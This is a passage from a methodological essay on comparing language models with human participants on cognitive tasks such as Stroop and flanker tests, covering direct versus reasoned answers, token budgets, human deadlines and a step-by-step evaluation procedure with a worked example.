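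This is fairly promising for tests of inhibition, since Stroop and flanker trials have only a few possible answers. The switch is less likely to work on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where people usually type a number.

### Lost ability or an unfamiliar format?

The 15-point loss could mean models can't solve some of these problems without writing down the steps. It could also mean they can, but do badly when they have to answer in a way their training rarely required.

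A more forceful method from the same study helps to separate these explanations. The researchers started the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, let the model continue, and scored only the first answer in the box. The table gives average accuracy for the four models tested, with the middle column calculated from the reported differences.

| Question type | Thinking off | Off, with a strict instruction | Off, with the reply already started |
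|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

On yes/no questions, the strict instruction removed nearly all visible reasoning without lowering scores. Starting the reply for the model lowered scores by 9 points on the same questions. Since these models could answer without written reasoning, the format probably caused the drop. Some models wrote their reasoning inside the answer box, left the box empty, or gave an answer and then corrected it, which suggests that the format interfered with their answers.

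On open-ended questions, both explanations probably apply. A school mathematics problem can take several steps, and a model that has to give a number first has nowhere to write them. But if the format lowers scores by 9 points on easy yes/no questions, it could lower them much more on open-ended ones. An evaluator could estimate this effect by including questions that the model can certainly answer at once, such as 3 + 4, since errors on those would come from the format.

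The strict instruction creates another problem because models followed it on only some questions. If they followed it more often on easy questions, an evaluator who discards the replies that didn't follow it will be left with an easier test. If the evaluator keeps every reply, the score will mix direct answers with reasoned ones.

### Reasoning without writing

Even a reply that contains only an answer can involve reasoning. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, built a test in which the first word of the reply shows the model's answer. In one item, the model has to respond in another language, such as German, if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. An unrelated task follows, such as explaining photosynthesis. The reply should be in German, and the model has to work that out before it writes anything.

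The 4,000 items covered eight kinds of reasoning, including causal, moral and spatial. The items were in English, but the correct reply was always in another language. Hagendorff and Fabi based this on the Stroop task, because the model has to override its tendency to reply in the language of the prompt.

The test covered 18 models and excluded reasoning models. GPT-4.5 did best, with about 75 per cent correct, followed by Grok-2 with 67 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B with 66 per cent. Small models did much worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 22 per cent and Llama 4 Scout 12 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from choosing between the two languages at random. They probably replied in English most of the time.

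A model could also get 75 per cent without any reasoning, by replying in the other language three quarters of the time whatever the question. To check for this, the researchers ran 800 items on which English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5 per cent. If a model ignored the problem, its scores on the two kinds of item would add up to 100. If GPT-4.5 was near the average on the English items, its scores add up to about 161, which is strong evidence that it was solving the problems. By the same rough calculation, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores add up to 108 and Llama 4 Scout's to 98, so there is little or no evidence that these two models were solving them.

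Another experiment used sums with increasingly large numbers. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4 per cent and declined only slightly as the numbers grew, while Llama 3.1 405B declined steeply. But the sum stated in these items was always wrong by about 20 per cent, so a model could get them right by making a rough estimate or by always choosing the same option. Hagendorff and Fabi acknowledge that they can't tell when a model is using a shortcut.

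Still, comparing two sums and choosing a language takes more steps than following the instruction to name the ink color and ignore the word. If GPT-4.5 could do the first task in early 2025 without writing out its steps, a strong model may already do a good deal of rule-following when it answers a Stroop trial directly. A weaker model may be able to do much less before its first word.

### What a direct answer does limit

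A direct answer limits how many steps the network can carry out one after another. If a network has $L$ layers and writes $n$ tokens of reasoning before its answer, then

$$\text{longest possible sequence of layers} = L \times (n + 1)$$

because the result of each pass can feed into the next through the text. A network with 60 layers has at most 60 steps in a row for a direct answer and 24,060 after 400 tokens of reasoning.

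The total amount of computation can still vary between direct answers. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted meaningless tokens, such as spaces, full stops or dashes, into prompts just before the word "Answer:". The network runs each token through all its layers, and the answer can draw on the results. These extra calculations run in parallel, so they do not add to the number of steps that must happen one after another.

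The largest gain in accuracy was 12.4 points, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Larger models generally gained much less. With more than about 1,000 extra tokens, accuracy on multiple-choice questions usually fell to roughly the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues had found no benefit from rows of dots in much older models, so the effect depends on the model and the kind of token. An evaluator who compares direct answers under two sets of instructions should therefore keep the prompts about the same length.

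Taking a model's prediction from an early layer may be a closer counterpart to a human deadline. *Signatures of human-like processing* (2025) describes a finding by Kuribayashi and colleagues that predictions from a network's early layers corresponded better to fast measures of human reading, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, while those from later layers corresponded better to slower brain responses.

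An evaluator could use this on the Stroop task by reading the network's provisional answer after each layer. If, for GREEN in red ink, "green" is ahead in the middle layers and "red" is ahead at the end, the network would resemble the people in Lee and colleagues' flanker experiment, who followed the outer arrows at first and then mostly recovered. The method requires access to the network's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models. Early layers may also give poor answers because the network hasn't finished processing the input, so the evaluator would need neutral words as a comparison.

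### Telling a model to hurry

A much easier method is to tell the model it has only a few seconds. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tried this with judgements about whether somebody has broken a rule.

Suppose an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Somebody who wears brand new shoes inside breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose. Somebody with very dirty bare feet does the opposite. In an earlier experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, people who had to answer within 4 seconds gave more weight to the purpose and less to the text than people who had to wait 15 seconds.

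Nunes and colleagues gave models the same cases and added a reminder to each, either that they had only 4 seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. A valid reply was a single token, the number of the chosen option. The model therefore did practically the same amount of computation in both conditions, and only the wording of the prompt differed.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B gave the same answers whether they were told to hurry or to reflect. When only the text of a rule was broken, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that the rule had been violated in 54 per cent of cases when told to hurry and 70 per cent when told to reflect. Claude 3 Opus went from 89 to 98 per cent. People's judgments changed in the same direction. But when only the rule's purpose was broken, Gemini's judgments hardly changed, and Claude became more likely to see a violation when told to reflect, the opposite of the change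 in people.

Four newer models also gave conflicting results. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people for both text and purpose, while Qwen3 and GPT-5 Mini gave more weight to the purpose when told to reflect. These effects often appeared or disappeared when the researchers reworded the system prompt or swapped the numbers of the options. Some of those prompts did not require an answer of only a number, so some replies in this second experiment may have been longer than one token.

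If a model changes its answer when told to hurry, the cause can't be that it had less time to think. The model may be imitating a hurried person or repeating a pattern from published research. Nunes and colleagues suggest that a model which understands rules should ignore the instruction to hurry, since nothing about the case has changed. Whether or not that is right, an evaluator who puts "answer within one second" in a Stroop prompt is testing how the model responds to those words.

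The researchers also changed how much five newer reasoning models reasoned. Three showed no detectable change in their judgements between low, medium and high effort, although 60 runs at each level may have been too few to detect small changes. Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to the text as effort increased, whereas people give it more weight when they have longer. On this task, neither the words about time nor changing the amount of reasoning reliably reproduced the effect of a deadline.

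### Setting a reasoning budget

Effort settings may not restrict a model much. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on six reasoning tasks at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the models wrote about the same number of tokens at every level. The setting made more difference on tasks that needed longer reasoning, but still far less than the choice of task did.

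Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting acts as an upper limit on reasoning, and that training determines how much of it the model uses. Similarly, a person who needs two seconds to do a sum will behave the same whether the limit is ten seconds or a minute. The deadlines in Lee and colleagues' experiment affected people because they allowed less time than people would otherwise have taken. Hu and Wang tested only one family of models, and effort settings may have a larger effect in others.

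Cutting the reasoning off partway and making the model answer is closer to a real deadline. This can have a large effect. For example, different token limits shifted Qwen3-8B's interpretation of "some" in opposite directions. But people who know about a deadline can prepare for it, whereas a model usually writes as if there were no limit. If it starts by restating the instructions, a limit of 50 tokens may cut it off before it starts working on the question.

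### Do reasoning tokens track human time?

An evaluator who wants a token budget to match a human deadline would need to know how many tokens correspond to a second. The best-known evidence comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), in which Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the same problems and compared people's response times with the number of tokens in the model's reasoning. They counted tokens because a model's processing time depends largely on its hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

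The problems came from seven tasks, ranging from arithmetic and syllogisms to ARC puzzles, in which people work out how one coloured grid turns into another. Within each task, the problems that took people longer tended to take the model more tokens. Davidson gives the correlations as .34 to .89, and Hu and Wang give the average as .57. At that average, the length of the model's reasoning accounts for about a third (.57 squared) of the variation in human response time. When the researchers compared the tasks' averages, the correlation was .97. Arithmetic was quickest for both people and the model, and the ARC puzzles took both the longest.

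Long problems take longer to read, which could produce some of this correlation. Arthur (2026) adjusted for length in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. 120 people read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. Across 160 such items, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from .23 to .55. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model prompted to think step by step, reached .20, not reliably lower than DeepSeek-R1's .33.

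The length of a model's reasoning on the same item varies from run to run, just as one person's response time does. Arthur also found that averaging 25 runs of gpt-oss-20b raised the model's correlation from .41 to .55. A single run per item may therefore make the relation look weaker than it is.

Grouping items has an even larger effect. In Davidson's study, 1,854 people and six reasoning models chose which of two offensive social media posts was more likely to break a policy on hate speech. For individual decisions, the correlation between people's time and models' tokens was only .15 to .19. When Davidson averaged the decisions by the types of offensive language in the two posts, it rose to .85 to .93. The figure of .97 for whole tasks also comes from averages, so it doesn't show that token counts can predict how long a person will take on a particular problem.

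The correspondence may not extend to quick, intuitive judgements. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) compared people's response times with the reasoning lengths of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in two experiments using invented Italian words. In one, people saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, seemed closer in meaning. In the other, they matched an invented word to one of two real ones.

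Two models, two experiments and two versions of the prompt gave eight correlations. Only one of them, .28, was statistically significant, and eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no general correspondence on these tasks. Each experiment had only 50 items, so a correlation of .2 would usually have gone undetected. But the eight correlations average about .10, and one as strong as the average de Varda and colleagues found would almost certainly have been detected.

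Choosing between *enfi* and *mavinchi*, or naming an ink colour, involves no obvious steps to write down. In de Langis and colleagues' flanker task, the models' reasoning was equally long on congruent and incongruent rows, although people are slower on incongruent ones. The number of reasoning tokens seems to track people's response times best on problems that people solve in steps, which are the least like tests of automatic cognition.

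### What the correlations mean

In letters to the journal that published de Varda and colleagues' study, several researchers questioned what these correlations show. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that models write at length even about 2 + 2, and that raising the effort setting barely changed accuracy on five of six tasks. They suspect that models have learned to be wordy. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike but work very differently, as a bird and a car do when they travel to the same place. Yueqing Hu argued that the written reasoning may not reflect the underlying computation.

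De Varda and colleagues replied that they were comparing how much effort problems demand, not claiming that people and models solve them in the same way. This narrower claim seems right. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums, such as sums with and without carrying, and the models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons, a pattern that wordiness alone would not produce. But the narrower claim requires only that people and models share a ranking of problems by difficulty, and that ranking is not enough to set a limit on a model's reasoning that matches a person's deadline.

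### Why there is no exchange rate

Studies in this area usually take logarithms of both quantities, because a few problems take far longer than the rest. The relation they look for is

$$\log(\text{tokens}) = a + b \log(\text{seconds}) + \text{noise}$$

A high correlation means that the noise is small compared with the trend. It does not reveal $a$ or $b$, and converting seconds into tokens requires both. In this invented example, both models correlate perfectly with the person:

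| Problem | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 second | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Medium | 2 seconds | 200 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Hard | 4 seconds | 400 tokens | 16,000 tokens |

A two-second deadline would correspond to 200 tokens for Model A and 4,000 for Model B. Doubling the deadline would double Model A's token budget and quadruple Model B's.

Real models differ in this way too. When both posts in Davidson's study contained the same slur, which made the choice harder, people took 31 per cent longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 51 per cent more tokens, and Qwen 3.5 9B wrote 306 per cent more.

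An evaluator could estimate $a$ and $b$ for one model on one task, but the result might not apply to other models or tasks. Human response times include the time taken to see the stimulus and press a key, which is a large part of a one-second Stroop response. A model's token count includes nothing comparable. The rate would also depend on how developers trained the model. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models that learned by copying another model's written reasoning had an average correlation of .34 with human times, compared with .64 for the models they copied. The reasoning version of Llama in the flanker study learned this way.

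Models also use tokens for different purposes at different points in their reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data by comparing attempts at the same problem. On ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones. Some people who failed seem to have given up early, after few changes to the grid, although others worked for a long time and still failed. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Failed attempts also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" than successful attempts of the same length.

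A short deadline would then stop many people who were on their way to the right answer, whereas a token limit would mostly cut off model attempts that were going to fail anyway. The evidence for this is incomplete, because Wang had only one run of each model on each puzzle. Failed attempts could be longer partly because weaker models write more, and the difference between people and models was less clear on a relational reasoning task.

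An evaluator can avoid the conversion by testing people at several deadlines and a model at several token budgets, then comparing their patterns of errors. In the flanker task, Lee and colleagues' participants went through a stage of following the outer arrows as they were given more time. If a model did the same as its budget grew, that would suggest a similar conflict between habit and instruction, however many tokens it used. A model that went straight from guessing to correct answers would show no sign of the habit that the test is meant to make people suppress.

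## When should a comparison include extended reasoning?

Whether to let a model reason depends on what the evaluator wants to claim about it. Most comparisons with people support one of three claims, and each needs a different reasoning setting and a different group of people.

| Claim | Reasoning | People to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a human-like automatic process | Excluded from the main result | People answering under a deadline |
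| The model can do the task | Allowed | People with as much time as they want |
| A deployed system will behave in a certain way | Set as users will have it | People doing the same job in normal conditions, if anyone |

The evaluator should decide what claim the comparison will test before running anything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide it released for comment. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the guide starts with defining the objective before covering how to run the tests and report them.

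### Claims about automatic processes

If an evaluator wants to show that a model reads words automatically, as people do, the main result should come from direct answers. Researchers dispute whether reasoning invalidates a test of inhibition, but a response is hard to call automatic when it follows 300 words of reasoning about an ink colour.

Excluding reasoning doesn't disadvantage the model here, because a high score isn't the goal. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which means making similar errors and being unsure about similar things. A model that never makes a mistake on incongruent trials performs at least at human level, but its accuracy isn't evidence of a human-like reading habit.

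The evaluator also has to look at which errors the model makes. Hou and colleagues compared models with people on the n-back task, a memory test that involves matching letters to earlier ones. Like people, the models wrongly reported matches for lures, which match a letter in a nearby but incorrect position. But they also reported matches for ordinary non-matching letters about 26 percentage points more often than people did. Reporting only the lure errors would have made the models seem much more human-like than they were.

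Even closely matching errors wouldn't prove that the model and people use the same process. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) similarly point out in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that a mechanism sufficient for a visual task may not be necessary for it.

### Claims about ability

An evaluator testing whether a model can do a task should allow reasoning and compare the model with people who aren't rushed. The evaluator should also measure the human score, even when the task looks easy. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine existing benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgements, and the participants' answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7 per cent of the time.

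The ability being tested also needs a precise description. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), players had four buttons. One turned up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then guessed which one was biased. People and models got the same instructions. People guessed correctly in about 61 per cent of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The best possible strategy would have succeeded in 67.8 per cent.

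Guiomar and colleagues then separated each player's shortfall into the loss from choosing uninformative buttons and the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion. Across eight models, raising the reasoning effort from low to high reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. Every model still lost more than people did through its choice of buttons. It is therefore accurate to say that the best models can do this task with reasoning if we mean their overall scores, but misleading if we mean how well they gather evidence.

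The people in this study were also under some time pressure. They had a one-hour session for 100 games, or about 36 seconds per game, and might have done better with more time.

### Claims about deployed systems

Someone who sends an AI agent to buy groceries cares about what it buys, regardless of how it decides. An evaluator making a claim about such a system should test it with the reasoning setting that customers will get, even if that would make a poor psychology experiment.

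*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the reasoning setting can matter. The researchers sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online supermarket, where each agent chose one of two products in six categories. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. Half the agents had reasoning off and half had it set to high.

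Some agents saw a plain shop, while others saw one with a nudge, a design feature that steers people's choices without removing options. The nudge was either a preselected product or a label giving one product the highest customer satisfaction rate. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted product about half the time.

| Shop | Chose the promoted product, reasoning off | Chose the promoted product, reasoning high |
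|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning made agents less likely to keep a preselected product and slightly more likely to follow other customers. An evaluator who tested only preselected products would have concluded that reasoning protects agents from nudges.

Reasoning also affected individual models very differently, which the averages do not show. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84 per cent of the time without reasoning and 48 per cent with it, about the rate expected of an agent that ignored the nudge. GPT-5.4-mini hardly changed on preselected products, but its rate of following the satisfaction label rose from 91 to 99 per cent.

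An agent that follows a customer satisfaction label isn't clearly making a mistake. High satisfaction is a sensible reason to buy one carton of milk instead of another, whereas preselection gives no information about a product's quality. Whether the choice is a mistake matters for calling the agent biased, though not for predicting what it will buy.

Halimeh and colleagues recommend that organisations choose an agent's reasoning setting to suit the environment where it will be deployed. Their results cover only the two extremes, and a medium setting may not fall between them, since small and large reasoning budgets moved Qwen3-8B's reading of "some" in opposite directions.

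### Matching more than reasoning

A comparison can be unfair even when the amount of reasoning is right. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The dogs that the girl who the boys like feeds are hungry", where "are" has to agree with "dogs" despite the nouns in between. People did better than the models.

Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received detailed instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had been given.

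If an evaluator had turned on reasoning in response to the original result, the models might also have improved. The evaluator could then easily have concluded that models need reasoning to handle nested grammar, even though a few examples were enough.

Examples can also help too much, as when a few solved questions apparently gave GPT-3 a formula for the Cognitive Reflection Test. The evaluator should therefore give the model the same practice that people got, rather than add examples until the score stops rising.

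What a model writes before answering may matter more than how much it writes. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions, each with and without a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. Reasoning for longer didn't reliably make the models less susceptible to these details. But when one extra line in the prompt told them to restate every number before answering, irrelevant numbers influenced them less on all five items that tested this. With so few items, this result is only suggestive (p = .057).

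*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to match conditions for people and models, and draws on 258 published experiments. A single specification for each experiment generates both the web page that people see and the prompt that models receive, so the instructions, stimuli and answer options correspond closely. AI agents compare each specification with the original materials on ten points, including practice, feedback and timing. Researchers then check the specification, and the team also asked the original authors for reviews.

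Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants to check whether the conversion had distorted anything. The new participants' average answers had a squared correlation of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conversion therefore probably didn't cause most of the gap between the model and people.

CogGym doesn't match deliberation, however. The researchers used each model's default settings, with thinking on wherever it was available, and didn't analyse response times. For questions answered on a scale, the prompt asks for the answer first and then a brief reason, so a model without a thinking mode would normally answer before writing any reasoning. The results therefore mix direct and reasoned answers. This is a modest problem for judgements about blame or other people's beliefs, which people can usually make at their own pace, but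 it would be a serious one for the Stroop task.

### A procedure

These steps apply to tests with congruent and incongruent trials, and most of them apply to other tests too.

1. Name the construct. "Executive function" is too broad to settle anything. "Holding back the word 'green' in order to say 'red'" is specific enough to show which strategies would avoid the conflict.

2. Ask whether speed is part of it. Would a person who took a minute over each trial still have shown the ability? If so, the model can reason. If not, direct answers have to be the main result. Speed is part of what the Stroop task measures in people, but usually not part of what the Cognitive Reflection Test measures.

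3. Match the human instructions and deadline. The model should get the same wording, practice and feedback as people, and the same trials, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends. Telling a model to hurry doesn't give it less time, so the evaluator has to vary the deadline for people instead. Direct answers need a comparison group with a deadline, and reasoned answers need one without. The two-response procedure provides both from the same participants.

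4. Run the direct and reasoned conditions on the same weights. Kraishan could do this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but not with DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3's thinking model, which reasoned even at a budget of zero. For those two, the direct answers came from related models with different training.

5. Vary the reasoning budget and record how many tokens the model actually uses. Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens each time, so its three budgets were really one. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79 per cent of calls.

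6. Check that the direct answers are direct, because thinking switches are unreliable. Before their shopping experiment, Halimeh and colleagues asked the same six models to count letters in words such as "waspbewwy". With reasoning off, 59 per cent of the replies still worked through the word letter by letter. The rate was 100 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 33 to 96 per cent and made no difference to Claude's, which was already perfect. It would be wrong to conclude that Claude doesn't need written steps, since it wrote them in both conditions.

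7. Report accuracy on congruent and incongruent trials as well as the difference between them, since guessing can also produce a low interference score. Include neutral trials to catch misunderstood instructions.

8. Read the chains of thought for strategies that avoid the conflict. The evaluator should decide in advance what counts, for example numbering the letters in a flanker row but not repeating the instructions. This is practical even on a large scale. Halimeh and colleagues classified 6,000 letter-counting replies with both a pattern-matching program and a panel of three language models, and the two methods agreed on 99.8 per cent of the visible answers.

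The last step can't be conclusive. Kraishan cites earlier research in which reasoning models mentioned the hints that had influenced them less than half the time. If a chain of thought contains an avoidance strategy, that is a good reason to doubt that the score measures inhibition, but the absence of such a strategy doesn't prove that the model faced the conflict.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator gives people and one model the letter version of the flanker task. Each condition has 200 congruent and 200 incongruent rows. People do the task once with a 500-millisecond deadline and once without a deadline, and the model does it with and without reasoning.

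| Condition | Congruent | Incongruent | Interference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 500 ms deadline | 95% | 80% | 95 − 80 = 15 points |
| People, no deadline | 99% | 98% | 99 − 98 = 1 point |
| Model, direct answer | 96% | 66% | 96 − 66 = 30 points |
| Model, with reasoning | 99% | 97% | 99 − 97 = 2 points |

The four scores make six pairs, which support different claims.

| Pair | Scores | Claim it supports |
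|---|---|---|
| People with a deadline, model answering directly | 15 and 30 | The outer letters interfere with both, and with the model more than with people at this deadline |
| People without a deadline, model with reasoning | 1 and 2 | The model can do the task about as well as people who take their time |
| Model answering directly, model with reasoning | 30 and 2 | Reasoning removes most of this model's interference |
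| People with a deadline, people without one | 15 and 1 | Time pressure causes most of people's errors on incongruent rows |
| People with a deadline, model with reasoning | 15 and 2 | A system that reasons makes fewer of these errors than people in a hurry |
| People without a deadline, model answering directly | 1 and 30 | A system that answers at once makes more of these errors than people who take their time |

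The last two pairs are useful only for practical decisions, such as whether to replace a hurried worker with a reasoning system. They are also the easiest to misuse, because someone could cite 15 and 2 as proof that the model has superhuman inhibition, or 1 and 30 as proof that it can't ignore distractions at all.

The evaluator should also check how precise the scores are. If the rows are independent, the standard error of an interference score is

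$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n} + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}$$

where $p_c$ and $p_i$ are the accuracies on congruent and incongruent rows and $n$ is the number of rows of each kind. For the model with reasoning, this is about 1.4 points, so the 95 per cent margin around its score of 2 runs from roughly −1 to 5. The data can't show whether any interference is left. For direct answers the margin runs from about 23 to 37, so that interference is certainly real.

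Suppose the evaluator now reads the direct replies and finds that 40 of the 200 in each condition contained working, all with correct answers. Without those replies, the model got 152 of 160 congruent rows right (95 per cent) and 92 of 160 incongruent ones (57.5 per cent), so its interference score rises from 30 to 37.5 points. The model may have written out its working on particular kinds of row, so repeating the test in a format that allows only one letter would be better than dropping those replies.

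Suppose also that in most of its chains of thought, the model numbers the letters and looks up the middle one. Its score of 2 with reasoning is still good evidence that it can do the task, but poor evidence that it can suppress a response, because looking up the letter may have removed the need to suppress one.

### Do two conditions invite selective reporting?

An evaluator who tests a model both with and without extended reasoning can publish whichever result is more striking. Testing several token limits for reasoning and several answer formats gives the evaluator even more results to choose from.

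In Kraishan's results, for example, GPT-5.1's susceptibility to irrelevant details was 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody who wanted to show that reasoning makes models more biased could have published only that comparison. The difference was far from significant (p = .686 after correction for testing four families of models), and the average difference across the families was not significant either.

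Kraishan made selective reporting harder by fixing the research questions and the 30 items before collecting data, and by publishing the results for every family. A public, dated plan would be better because readers could check it. The plan should state the claim, since that determines which condition is the main one. If the claim is about a human-like automatic process, readers will notice a headline figure that comes from the reasoned condition.

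Running only one condition wouldn't solve the problem, because the evaluator would still have chosen which one to run, and nobody would know how the model would have scored in the other.

### What if no human condition matches a direct answer?

A person with half a second to respond and a network that has to answer after a pass or two face different limits, which is a serious objection to comparing the size of their interference scores. In the worked example, the model had twice as much interference as people, but only because the evaluator chose a deadline of 500 milliseconds. In Lee and colleagues' flanker experiment, human interference changed so quickly that a model with a score of 30 would seem better than people at one deadline and much worse at another a few hundred milliseconds longer.

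An evaluator can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing patterns of effects instead of their sizes. The evaluator can check whether the model's errors follow the outer letters or are random, whether its accuracy on neutral rows falls between its accuracy on the other two types, and whether the same rows are hard for both people and the model. None of these checks requires a deadline equivalent to a direct answer.

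Any other comparison depends on an assumption that connects a model's output to a human measure, which Shah and Varma (2025) call a linking hypothesis in *The potential*. One common linking hypothesis is that people take longer to read words to which a model assigns a low probability. Shah and Varma recommend stating such hypotheses and testing them on each task. The reading hypothesis, for example, works well in many studies but underestimates how much people slow down on sentences that mislead them about the grammar.

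The same could happen on the Stroop task if an evaluator treats a fall in the probability of the correct colour as equivalent to human slowing. They should first check that this measure reproduces a well-known human result, such as words interfering with colour naming much more than colours interfere with word reading. If it doesn't, they should drop the claim that the model's automatic processing resembles people's. Letting the model reason before answering wouldn't support that claim, though they could still test the model's ability and its behaviour in a real product.
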